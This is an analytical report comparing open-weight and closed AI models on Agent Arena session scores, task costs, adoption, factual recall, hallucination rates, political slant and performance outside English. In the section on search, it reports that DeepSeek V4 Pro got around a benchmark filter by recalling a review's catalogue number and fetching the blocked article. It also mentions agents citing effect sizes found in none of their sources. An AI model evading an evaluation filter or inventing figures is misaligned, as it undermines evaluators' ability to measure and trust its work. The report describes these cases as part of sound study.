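Agent Arena ranks models using sessions in which people bring their own tasks to an agent and judge whether the results are good enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the highest-ranked open-weight model on this leaderboard, but it ranks well below closed models that it nearly matches on coding benchmarks. Its low price per token is also a poor guide to what a finished task costs.

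### How Agent Arena turns sessions into scores

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, runs a site where people give tasks to an agent (Arena, 2026). Users submitted 160,480 tasks in one week around the launch of Arena's leaderboard in June 2026. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and image and video work at about 10% each. Sessions averaged 16.5 tool calls.

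Most of Arena's other leaderboards ask users to vote between two answers. In Agent Arena, each new session goes to one randomly chosen model, and the user never learns which. By November 2026, Arena was scoring the sessions on four signals with equal weight:

- Task Completion, formerly called Confirmed Success, records whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- Praise vs Complaint records whether explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints in the user's messages.
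- Steerability records whether users accept the agent's responses or have to correct them, and repeated corrections count more heavily.
- Bash Reliability records how often the agent's own mistakes cause a command to fail. (Bash is a program that runs typed commands.)

For each signal, Arena estimates how much a model changes the outcome compared with the average model:

effect of model m = E[Y(m)] − (1/M) Σ E[Y(m′)], summed over all M models,

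where Y(m) is the outcome a session would have if model m ran it. Nobody can observe the same session under every model. But because chance decides which model gets which session, no model systematically receives easier work or more patient users, and the average outcome of its sessions is a fair estimate of E[Y(m)].

Each model's score is relative to the average of the models compared, so it can change when a model is added or removed. Suppose three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of sessions. Their scores are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model is added with a success rate of 70%, the average rises from 50% to 55%, and the first model's score drops to +5 even though it still succeeds in 60% of sessions.

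Random assignment makes sessions comparable only at the start. Arena's original Steerability score covered only the moments after a user had corrected the agent, and how often that happens depends on the model. A model that makes many small, easily fixed errors could therefore look better at accepting corrections than a more careful model that fails mostly on hard problems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the score was changed on 30 September to give credit for getting things right the first time. On 12 October, Arena made a similar change to the Bash signal, which had ignored sessions without errors.

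Two weaknesses remain. A user who gives up silently leaves no click or complaint. Arena may also switch a session to another model when a response is about to fail. If it left those sessions out of the scores, unreliable models would look better than they are.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in real sessions

问舟 reports that when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, the model had a net improvement of +5.1% over more than 17,500 sessions, ranking first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026) also gives some figures for its predecessor.

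| Signal | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed Success | +3.8% | +3.9% |
| Praise vs Complaint | +1.3% | +7.7% |
| Steerability | — | +6.5% |
| Bash Reliability | −4.5% | +7.9% |
| Net improvement | +0.9% | +5.1% |

K3.1 Pro's scores on the four signals average 6.5%, which is higher than its headline figure. Arena's original list had a fifth signal, which penalised calls to tools that don't exist. If the headline figure still included that signal, K3.1 Pro would have scored about −0.5% on it.

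K3's score had apparently fallen a long way. 0dev's brief news summary, *Kimi K3 (Max) Claims Top Spot Among Open-Weight Models*, put it at +9.75% in July. Stronger rivals and the two scoring changes could both have contributed, so Agent Arena scores from different months are not comparable.

The leading closed models were far ahead on a chart that Arena published some time after 19 October, with Claude Opus 5.5 at +20.35% and GPT-6 Astra at +15.15%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, K3.1 Pro was within a point of Opus 5.5 and well ahead of Astra.

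K3.1 Pro also does worse than its benchmarks suggest when only coding sessions count, so the large amount of office work and conversation in Agent Arena may not fully explain the difference. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) placed it 24th of 69 on 22 November. The top 15 entries all came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the lowest of them scored 1,229, against 1,380 for Opus 5.5 and 1,279 for Astra. The rank somewhat overstates the number of better models, because Arena lists the same model separately at different levels of reasoning effort, and the top 15 entries include only 12 distinct models.

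Another possible explanation is that K3.1 Pro matches closed models only on certain kinds of programming. Moonshot's table, as reproduced by 问舟, supports this. K3.1 Pro scored 75.5% on DeepSWE and Opus 5.5 scored 74.2%, but on Program Bench K3.1 Pro scored 31.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 65.0%. Arena could test this explanation by sorting its coding sessions into narrower categories.

Training aimed at the benchmarks could also have inflated K3.1 Pro's results, but its gain in command-line skill looks real. Bash Reliability rose by 12.4 points between K3 and K3.1 Pro, and memorizing test tasks would not make commands fail less often in users' sessions. User confirmation that the task was done rose by only 0.1 points, though users may click to give this feedback too rarely to reveal a modest gain. If one session in ten produced a click, the margin of error for a model with 17,500 sessions would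 be about 2.3 points either way.

Users may also dislike waiting. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* puts K3.1 Pro at about 39 minutes per task on the company's Intelligence Index. Moonshot sells a faster version that takes about 17 minutes and gets the same score. If Arena randomly assigned sessions to the two versions, the difference in user feedback would show the effect of speed alone. Randomly assigning sessions to different harnesses would show the effect of the harness in the same way. Arena designed its method to vary harnesses as well as models but has so far published results only for models. A serious fault in K3.1 Pro's connection to Arena's harness is unlikely, because the model has a high Bash score.

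### What a task costs

Because a task's cost depends on token use as well as token prices, Arena divides sessions into tasks and adds up the cost of each. It counts at most the first three tasks in a session, because later ones carry a longer context, and popular models would otherwise look expensive merely because people keep working with them. The chart from autumn 2026 gives these median costs:

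| Model | Access | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, October version | open | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | open | +3.74% | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | +2.86% | $0.08 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | open | +2.54% | $0.06 |

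DeepSeek's model costs about a thirtieth as much as Opus 5.5, but small closed models compete with open ones at low prices. On coding tasks in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort scored 1,190 for $0.22, while DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 1,127 for $0.20. Arena did not plot K3.1 Pro because too few of its sessions had a measured cost. A median cost doesn't reflect how expensive the costliest tasks are, and those tasks can make up much of a company's bill.

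K3.1 Pro costs an average of $3.68 per task on the current version of Artificial Analysis' index. It cost $2.11 on the previous version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Token prices stayed the same, so the increase probably comes from the new mix of tests. In the earlier run, K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

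Open-weight models are not always cheaper to use than closed ones. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis published costs for both on the same version of the index. Among the open models, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.80. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. Within days, Artificial Analysis found three closed models that cost no more than GLM-5.2, the cheapest being GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21.

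On the long office projects of AA-Briefcase, output costs per task were more than ten times as high for Kimi K3 as for K2.6, because K3 used more tokens and each token cost more. Artificial Analysis measured 120,000 output tokens per task, up from 42,000 for K2.6, and Moonshot had raised the price from $4 to $15 per million output tokens. Together, these changes raised the output cost of one task from about $0.17 to $1.80. On the broader Intelligence Index, however, K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6, so a company can't infer its own costs from a different mix of tasks.

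A model with a high token price can still be cheaper to run than a competitor if it uses fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, but in September it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. It tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index at about 60% of the cost.

### A worked example with retries

Willison gives K3.1 Pro's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose a closed model at twice K3.1 Pro's prices, with a 90% discount on text it rereads from a cache, does a task using:

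- 60,000 output tokens at $20 per million, or $1.20
- 100,000 new input tokens at $4 per million, or $0.40
- 2 million cached input tokens at $0.40 per million, or $0.80

The attempt costs $2.40. An open model at half the price per token would cost $1.20 with the same number of tokens, a saving of 50%. If it used 1.5 times as many tokens of each kind, it would cost $1.80, a saving of 25%.

Failed attempts cost money too. If the user repeats a task until it succeeds, and attempts are independent, the expected cost per success is c/p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is the chance of success. With success rates of 80% for the closed model and 75% for the open one, the expected costs per success are $3.00 and $2.40, so the open model is 20% cheaper.

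Somebody also has to check each attempt. If that takes $3 of a worker's time, the costs become (2.40 + 3) / 0.80 = $6.75 and, for the open model, (1.80 + 3) / 0.75 = $6.40, a saving of only about 5%. With automatic checks the saving would return to 20%, so cheap open models suit work that software can verify. The calculation leaves out any harm from errors that the checks miss.

### Who uses open models

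Agent Arena cannot measure adoption, because Arena chooses the model for each session. The usual proxies for adoption are download counts from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, and traffic through marketplaces such as OpenRouter. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, calls the download counts very noisy but finds that most other measures of adoption follow them over time, especially in comparisons between American and Chinese models.

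According to Lambert, adoption is heavily concentrated in a few models. Researchers once did much of their work on Meta's Llama but now use Alibaba's Qwen by default. Among the largest models, however, Qwen is used less than its competitors. Companies building agents have asked him for small, fast models to handle repetitive parts of a larger job. He also expects open models to spread among governments that want AI under national control, and in poorer countries where businesses need more than a free chatbot. These are a close observer's impressions, and he gives no usage shares to support them.

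Downloads are a poor measure of how much work a model does. A hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while an automated test that fetches the weights every night adds about 30 downloads a month for a single user. GLM-5.3-Flash had four times as many downloads as the full GLM-5.3, but it didn't necessarily do four times as much work, because smaller models are easier to try and some people who try them never use them again.

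Traffic data come closer to measuring actual use, but they count tokens, so a model that generates 70% more text for the same work appears 70% more popular. Marketplace data also exclude customers who buy directly from a developer and all use on private machines. Lambert writes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it. If such a model runs on a company's own servers, it may process thousands of documents a day with no public record.

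Success rates in ordinary usage logs can also be misleading when used to compare models, because users choose which model to use for each task. A company that sends simple forms to an open model and difficult contracts to a closed one may record a higher success rate for the open model even if the closed one is better at both. Agent Arena avoids this problem by assigning models at random, but its users are people willing to give their work to an unknown model on an outside site. They are unlikely to include, for example, a hospital that runs an open model to keep its records private.

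### Repetitive automation and the advantage of user feedback

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, such as the routine processing behind a company's website. Because the task stays the same, a company can test a cheap model thoroughly and then leave it running. He expects closed models to dominate as assistants to office workers, who keep bringing them new problems.

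Lambert's argument for a lasting gap between closed and open-weight models starts with the claim that reinforcement learning works best on tasks like those a model will later face. People using Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex supply such tasks every day, and their corrections show where the agent failed. A closed laboratory can train on this feedback and release a better agent, which attracts more users and produces more feedback. Lambert thinks open-weight developers can keep up on established benchmarks but have less access to the everyday work that benchmarks miss.

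K3.1 Pro's results fit this account, since it does much worse against closed models in real sessions than on most coding benchmarks. Agent Arena's history also seems to show a growing gap. On 13 August 2026, GLM-5.2 scored +6.74%, 5.5 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. In the autumn chart, the best open model was about 15 points behind Opus 5.5. But Arena changed two signals in between, and it introduced the new Steerability rule partly because the old one did not credit the newest frontier models for needing fewer corrections. Arena has promised to recalculate earlier scores under the new rules, which would show how much the gap has really grown.

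In the August figures, open models were also close behind in everyday work. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 (+6.89%) at a quarter of the cost per task. Opus 4.6 was about four months older, so the lag was about the same as on the composite indices. If user feedback gave closed laboratories a large advantage that benchmarks don't measure, the lag in real sessions should have been longer.

Cheap closed models make the other half of Lambert's prediction less certain. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.04 per task on Agent Arena, against $0.21 for GLM-5.2, though Luna scored 2.5 points lower. A company automating a simple job might choose Luna on price. However, Willison found that an open model, the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about $0.028 per task on the Artificial Analysis index.

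Open-weight developers can also get some feedback from users. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access to their own models and can learn from those customers, as far as their terms allow. They learn from people who download the weights and run them privately only if those users report back.

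## Tests of factual knowledge

The largest open-weight models recall fewer facts than closed models they match in programming and science. They do not seem to guess more often, and developers have changed how often their models guess between releases. A model's answers can also be politically slanted. In a US government test in late 2025, one Chinese open model repeated Chinese government positions far more often in Chinese than in English.

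Older knowledge tests no longer separate the leading models. In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects with up to ten options per question. Picking an answer from a list is easier than recalling it, so newer tests don't provide answer options.

### Accuracy and the hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Like OpenAI's older SimpleQA, it asks factual questions that have a definite answer. Each response counts as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, which gives three scores:

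- accuracy = correct / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. It measures how often the model gives a false answer when it has no correct one. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, with no partial answers:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
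|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 32 | 8 | 60% | 32/40 = 80% | 28 |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 40% | 12/60 = 20% | 28 |

Model A recalls 50% more facts than model B but guesses four times as often when it cannot recall the correct answer. Their net scores are equal, but they suit different jobs. An agent built on model B can search the web whenever the model declines to answer. Model A's false answers look the same as its correct ones, and can cause errors in every later step.

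*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that received a false answer rather than a refusal. It therefore gave about 40 false answers per 100 questions. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis found in June 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A low rate is not evidence of knowledge, because a program that declined every question would score 0%.

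### Scores of the leading models

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These figures imply that it missed only 21 of every 100 questions but gave false answers to about 12 of those rather than declining to answer, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%.

Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores, so the older results below are not comparable with Fable 5.2's. The last column is accuracy minus net score.

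| Model | Access | Release | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | November 2025 | 54% | 88% | 13 | 41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | about 33% | 65% | −11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | April 2026 | 33% | 39% | 6 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | open | July 2026 | 46% | 51% | 18 | 28 |

K2.5's accuracy can be calculated from its hallucination rate and the net score that Artificial Analysis (2026) published. K2.5 and K2.6 recalled the same share of facts, so the whole 17-point gain in net score came from K2.6 declining questions that K2.5 would have got wrong.

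On the same 100 questions, K3 gave 13 more correct answers than K2.6 and about one more false one. Artificial Analysis described K3's higher hallucination rate as a regression. That rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, and it rose mainly because the second number fell from 67 for K2.6 to 54 for K3.

In the spring of 2026, open models compared well with closed ones on how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 39% for K2.6, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 34% for the open MiniMax-M2.7. Xiaomi's open MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the third-lowest rate on the chart, 25%, behind two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20.

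### Whether open models know less

Comparing K3 with GPT-5.5 helps test this claim because Artificial Analysis rated them as similar in overall ability. In Moonshot AI's own table, both scored 93.5% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and K3 led on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 88.3% to 83.4%. On AA-Omniscience, however, Artificial Analysis measured 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5, 11 points more than K3. K3 also recalled less than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released eight months earlier, although estimates of K3's general lag at release were only three to five months.

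Some of this gap may come from guessing, since guesses are sometimes right. Gemini 3 Pro left about 5 questions in 100 without a full answer and K3 left about 26. To match Gemini 3 Pro's score, K3 would have had to get 8 of those 26 right, or about 30%. That seems high for questions the model had declined to answer in full, so guessing probably explains only part of the gap.

On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, K3 scored 43.5% without tools against 41.4% for GPT-5.5. The exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and many depend on reasoning as well as recall. HLE-Diamond, the newer 1,000-question edition, is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions. K3 can make up for missing facts by reasoning on such tests, but not on AA-Omniscience.

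### Model size and recall

The usual explanation for weak recall is that the model has too few parameters. An isolated fact, such as the year of a minor court ruling, helps a model with almost nothing else, so the network has to store it separately, and a larger network has more room. Training can fit a method of reasoning into a much smaller network because the same method applies to thousands of problems.

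The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Artificial Analysis found a strong correlation between model size and accuracy but none between size and hallucination rate. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 beat much larger models on net score. Accuracy in the Kimi series is consistent with the correlation. It stayed the same from K2.5 to K2.6, which both have about a trillion parameters, and rose by 13 points with K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Skill with tools doesn't follow size in the same way, since K3.1 Pro is no larger than K3 but far better at terminal work.

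Total parameter count is the natural measure of a mixture-of-experts model's size when comparing factual knowledge, because a fact can be stored in an expert that the router rarely selects. The Kimi results can't confirm this, since K3 has more total parameters than K2.6 but also uses more per token. The results also don't separate the effect of size from that of training data, because K3 is newer and was probably trained on more or better text.

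It is also unclear whether closed models recall more because they are larger, since their developers seldom publish sizes. One exception is Grok 4, which had the highest accuracy when AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) linked that result to Elon Musk's statement that the model has 3 trillion parameters, and suggested that it may be larger than GPT-5. K3 is nearly as large as Grok 4. If GPT-5.5 is no larger than K3, its better recall must come from its data or training.

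### Moonshot's hallucination figures

Moonshot reported a hallucination rate of 8.3% for K3.1 Pro, down from 23.4% for K3. It gave the models difficult prompts designed to provoke errors, split each answer into separate claims and calculated the share that were false, according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜.

K3 has two published hallucination rates, 23.4% from Moonshot and 51% from Artificial Analysis. They are compatible because they use different denominators. Moonshot's rate is a share of claims, and a long answer may contain dozens of true claims and one false one. Artificial Analysis's rate is the number of false answers on AA-Omniscience as a share of the questions K3 failed to answer correctly. The same false answers make up 28% of all questions and about 38% of those K3 answered either rightly or wrongly.

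The percentage of claims that are false can also fall without a model becoming more reliable. An answer with 5 false claims out of 21 has a rate of 24%. If the model adds 39 safe, obvious claims and keeps the same five errors, the rate drops to 8.3%. The number of false claims per answer would stay at five, so counting them would avoid this problem.

A large real improvement is still plausible. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and Artificial Analysis had already found that guessing fell sharply from K2.5 to K2.6 while recall stayed the same. If K3.1 Pro improved in the same way, it declines more questions than K3 but recalls about as many facts. Moonshot chose the prompts and scored its own model, so the drop to 8.3% is weaker evidence than a similar drop on AA-Omniscience.

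### How far search makes up for missing knowledge

An agent with web access doesn't need every fact in its weights. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised K3's score from 43.5% to 56.0% and Claude Fable 5's from 53.3% to 63.0%, which narrowed the gap from about 10 points to 7. Six months earlier, tools had moved Kimi K2.5 ahead of GPT-5.2. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5* lists K2.5 at 30.1% and GPT-5.2 at 34.5% without tools. With tools, K2.5 scored 50.2% and GPT-5.2 45.5%.

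An agent with web access can also find the test's answers. Moonshot AI therefore blocked the website Hugging Face during this exam, according to its *Kimi K2 Thinking*.

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* Their benchmark, SciConBench, takes questions from Cochrane reviews, in which medical researchers gather the studies on a question and write a conclusion. The agent must write its own conclusion in one paragraph. Models ran without tools, with tools for searching and reading the web, and with the same tools behind a filter that removed Cochrane pages, copies of the review and search results newer than the review.

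A language model then split both conclusions into single facts and compared them. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion covers. The final score, factual F1, combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an agent states 20 facts. The review supports 10 of them and contradicts one, and the agent covers 4 of the reviewers' 10 facts. Its precision is 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is about 0.43.

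| Model | Access | No tools | Tools | Tools, source answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open | 0.228 | 0.389 | 0.248 |
| DR Tulu | open | — | 0.175 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
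| o3-deep-research | closed | — | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Jung and colleagues tested most models on 268 reviews, but tested K3 on only 100 because of its cost. Tools raised GLM-5.2's score by 0.171, the largest gain in the study, and the filter removed 0.149 of that gain. The remaining 0.022 is below 0.037, the smallest difference they estimate their sample can reliably detect. Nearly all of GLM-5.2's gain therefore came from finding the published review or material derived from it.

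The middle column is the relevant one for someone who wants a medical answer, because for them finding the published review is a good outcome. GLM-5.2 with open search beat every closed system in the main comparison except o3-deep-research, though those systems were older. The filtered column is a better guide to questions that no reviewer has yet answered. In that column, search added almost nothing for any open model.

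The open models' scores without tools may be too high, which would make search look less useful than it is. Their developers don't publish the date at which the training data ends, so the models may have learned some of these reviews in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a hint of this when it got around the filter by recalling a review's catalogue number from memory and using it to fetch the article from a medical database. Jung and colleagues then blocked this workaround.

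Search helped the small Qwen3.5-9B considerably. Without tools, it scored 0.088 below DeepSeek V4 Pro. With open search, the gap fell to 0.056, and Qwen3.5-9B scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. With filtered search, the gap was 0.078, almost as large as without tools. DR Tulu, a small open model that the research institute Ai2 trained for research tasks, had the weakest results in the table. Its small size alone does not explain this, because it also relied almost entirely on short extracts from papers, rarely opened a page, and had trouble following the instructions for its answer. Qwen3.5-9B read full texts more often.

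More searching would not fix most of the errors. Jung and colleagues examined 20 agent records and found that the agent had combined the evidence badly in 18 and had retrieved or chosen sources badly in six. Some agents presented very uncertain evidence as firm, or gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Searching also raised GPT-5.1's cost from 4.6 to 14 cents, with about 14 tool calls per question, for a gain of 0.012.

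A newer round in September 2026 used 185 recent reviews with the filter on. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 0.411. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 0.324, Kimi K3 0.323 and GLM-5.3 0.321, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312. On this task, the open models scored well below one closed model and about the same as the others.

These scores understate how much of the agents' writing is true, because a correct fact that isn't in the review lowers precision just as a made-up one does. In the main comparison, only about 4 to 8% of the facts that agents stated contradicted the review, and many more were missing from it. Whether a fact is supported is also hard to judge. Two doctors agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52), and the judging model agreed with them about as well as they did with each other. High scores are possible, though, since the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues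 submitted them as answers.

### Agreement with Chinese government narratives

A model can recall facts well, rarely guess and still give slanted answers. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for such slant by asking it questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and checking the answers against a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. Its Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points on average, its English answers with about 7%, and its Spanish and Arabic answers with even fewer. The Chinese figure was about the same as that for DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

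CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but it covers only answers that repeat talking points. It misses refusals to discuss a protest, for example, and may miss answers that leave the protest out. Studying those forms of censorship would require counting refusals and checking answers for missing facts.

The difference between languages is more informative than either score alone, because some talking points may be partly true or widely accepted, and even a neutral model might score above zero. If the questions were the same in both languages, the choice of topics can't explain the 19-point gap. It could come from deliberate training, or from Chinese-language text that already contains the official view. Testing an American model in Chinese would help to separate these causes, because its training data would include some of the same text but it would not have had the same deliberate training.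 CAISI included GPT-5 in its chart but did not discuss the result in its written findings.

CAISI is part of the US government and tested for the narratives of a rival state, so replication by researchers elsewhere would be valuable. Its test does not cover American official positions, so a low score shows that a model agrees little with one government but not that it is neutral. A fairer test would put contested claims from several governments to American and Chinese models in the same languages.

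The result is also more than a year old. Moonshot has since released K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro, and within months further training changed how often these models guess. It could have changed their political answers just as quickly, in either direction, so a new test is needed to know whether the 26% holds for K3.1 Pro. CAISI enlarged its question set between its earlier DeepSeek report and the Kimi evaluation, and it warns against comparing scores across the two. To show a trend, a new test would have to rerun the older models on the same questions.

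## The same tasks in other languages

Kimi K2 Thinking repeated government positions more often in Chinese than in English, and the language of a request also affects whether an agent completes an ordinary task. On four benchmarks from 2026, nearly every agent did worse in other languages than in English. Scores usually dropped more for open-weight models than for closed ones, but many of the open models were smaller or older than the closed ones. The evidence suggests that training data is a more likely cause than openness.

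### How a bad translation can look like a failed agent

A parallel benchmark gives agents the same tasks in several languages. The request and the contents of the environment, such as emails, product names and calendar entries, are translated, but identifiers, dates and program code stay the same. The checker applies the same standard in every language. The cross-lingual gap is how far the success rate in another language falls below the rate in English.

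Translating a task can make it impossible to complete. If the request and the product database use different translations of the same name, the agent searches for a name that isn't in the database. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BABELARENA*, measured this on 40 tasks adapted into Chinese. When a model translated each piece of text separately, eight tasks had broken references. Reusing one translation for each name cut that number to three, and further checks by three models and human reviewers cut it to one.

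Even when a translation works, its quality also affects scores. Caciolai and colleagues translated the OmnilingualGAIA2 tasks with Gemma 4 31B, then again with a weaker translator, Qwen3.6-27B. Two agents attempted both versions, and each solved about 4 percentage points fewer tasks in the weaker translation. The smallest single-attempt gap between English and other languages in the study was 7.7 points, about twice as large.

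A biased checker can have the same effect. Software can compare calendar entries, but a language model has to judge the messages an agent writes. The judge's original instructions contained only English examples, which could lead it to reject good messages in other languages. Caciolai and colleagues rewrote the instructions and compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts. On the runs that depended on the judge, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.97 in English to 0.89 in Turkish. Some odd verdicts remained. In one Spanish run, the judge rejected an email for misspelling a name as "Dupon", although the agent had written "Dupont". In Japanese, it rejected two messages for leaving out a currency unit but accepted a third with the same omission.

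### Ten languages on a simulated phone

OmnilingualGAIA2 has 640 tasks in English and ten other languages: Spanish, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Turkish, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Seven agents attempted every task three times. The table shows pass@3, the percentage of tasks solved in at least one attempt.

| Agent | Access | English | Other languages | Drop in points | Share of English score lost |
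|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 | 33% |

Every open model's score fell more outside English than any closed model's. Kimi K2.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.3 points in English but by only 0.8 in the other languages. The smaller lead comes from the averages in Caciolai and colleagues' table, although they write that K2.6 fell behind Gemini in those languages. K2.6 ran in a different harness from the other agents because it had failed in theirs, which makes its comparison with Gemini less exact. It was strongest at search tasks, where its average outside English,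 84.8%, was the highest of all seven agents.

The difference between open and closed models is less clear for single attempts. Outside English, the share of failed runs rose by 17.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.1 for K2.6 and 9.3 for GPT-5.4. Claude often still found a solution within three attempts, so much of its loss does not appear in pass@3. The share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell by 17.5 points. A user with only one attempt would therefore notice the change of language more with Claude than with K2.6, though Claude would still succeed more often.

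Scores were lowest in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. On tasks that test whether an agent can adapt to changes, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 48.1% in English and 15.6% in Hindi. Chinese has a great deal of training text, so a shortage of it can't explain the low scores there. Part of the explanation is that these three languages don't use the Latin alphabet, but some names in the data are written in it. Claude often searched for a person or place in only one script when the tool had the name in the other, even though its reasoning had often included both forms. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that this lowers Claude's pass@3 by about 2 points, roughly half the gap between its scores in these languages and in ones such as Spanish and Indonesian.

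Larger models still did worse in other languages than in English. In a separate test of four Qwen3.5 models, the weakest, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, solved 17.8% of tasks in English on a single attempt and averaged 9.7% in the other languages. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, solved 31.6% and 18.8%. The gap grew from about 8 points to 13, but as a share of the English score it fell slightly, from 45% to 40%. The largest model beat the weakest in every language, but the ranking did not follow total size. A dense model with 27 billion parameters came second overall and beat the largest in Japanese. More reasoning also did little to close the gap. Raising Claude's reasoning setting from high to a still higher level narrowed its average gap in Italian, Japanese and Turkish only from 9.2 points to 7.8.

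### More reading, fewer actions

Caciolai and colleagues found that Claude, GPT-5.4 and K2.6 all used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up when they worked outside English. The share of calls that changed something, such as sending an email or saving an item, fell from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude, from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.3% to 28.0% for K2.6.

These shifts are small, but they fit the kinds of failure that became more common. Almost all the additional failures came from agents taking the wrong number of state-changing actions or writing a message that the judge rejected. Errors in quantities and categories hardly increased. The agents could still count and sort in other languages, but they had more trouble working out which actions the user wanted.

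The three agents responded differently, however. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls outside English, with no clear benefit. Claude seemed to stop early. On the tasks where it did worse than in English, it made 11 fewer calls on average.

### How much of the gap is the agent's fault

Caciolai and colleagues had a language model compare Claude's failed runs with its successful English runs on the same tasks, to separate the agent's failures from faults in the benchmark. When Claude failed every attempt at a task in a language, the model attributed 59% of the failed runs to translation and 33% to Claude. When Claude succeeded in some attempts, the model attributed 12% of the failed runs to translation and 75% to Claude. One would expect this difference, because a broken translation spoils every attempt at the task.

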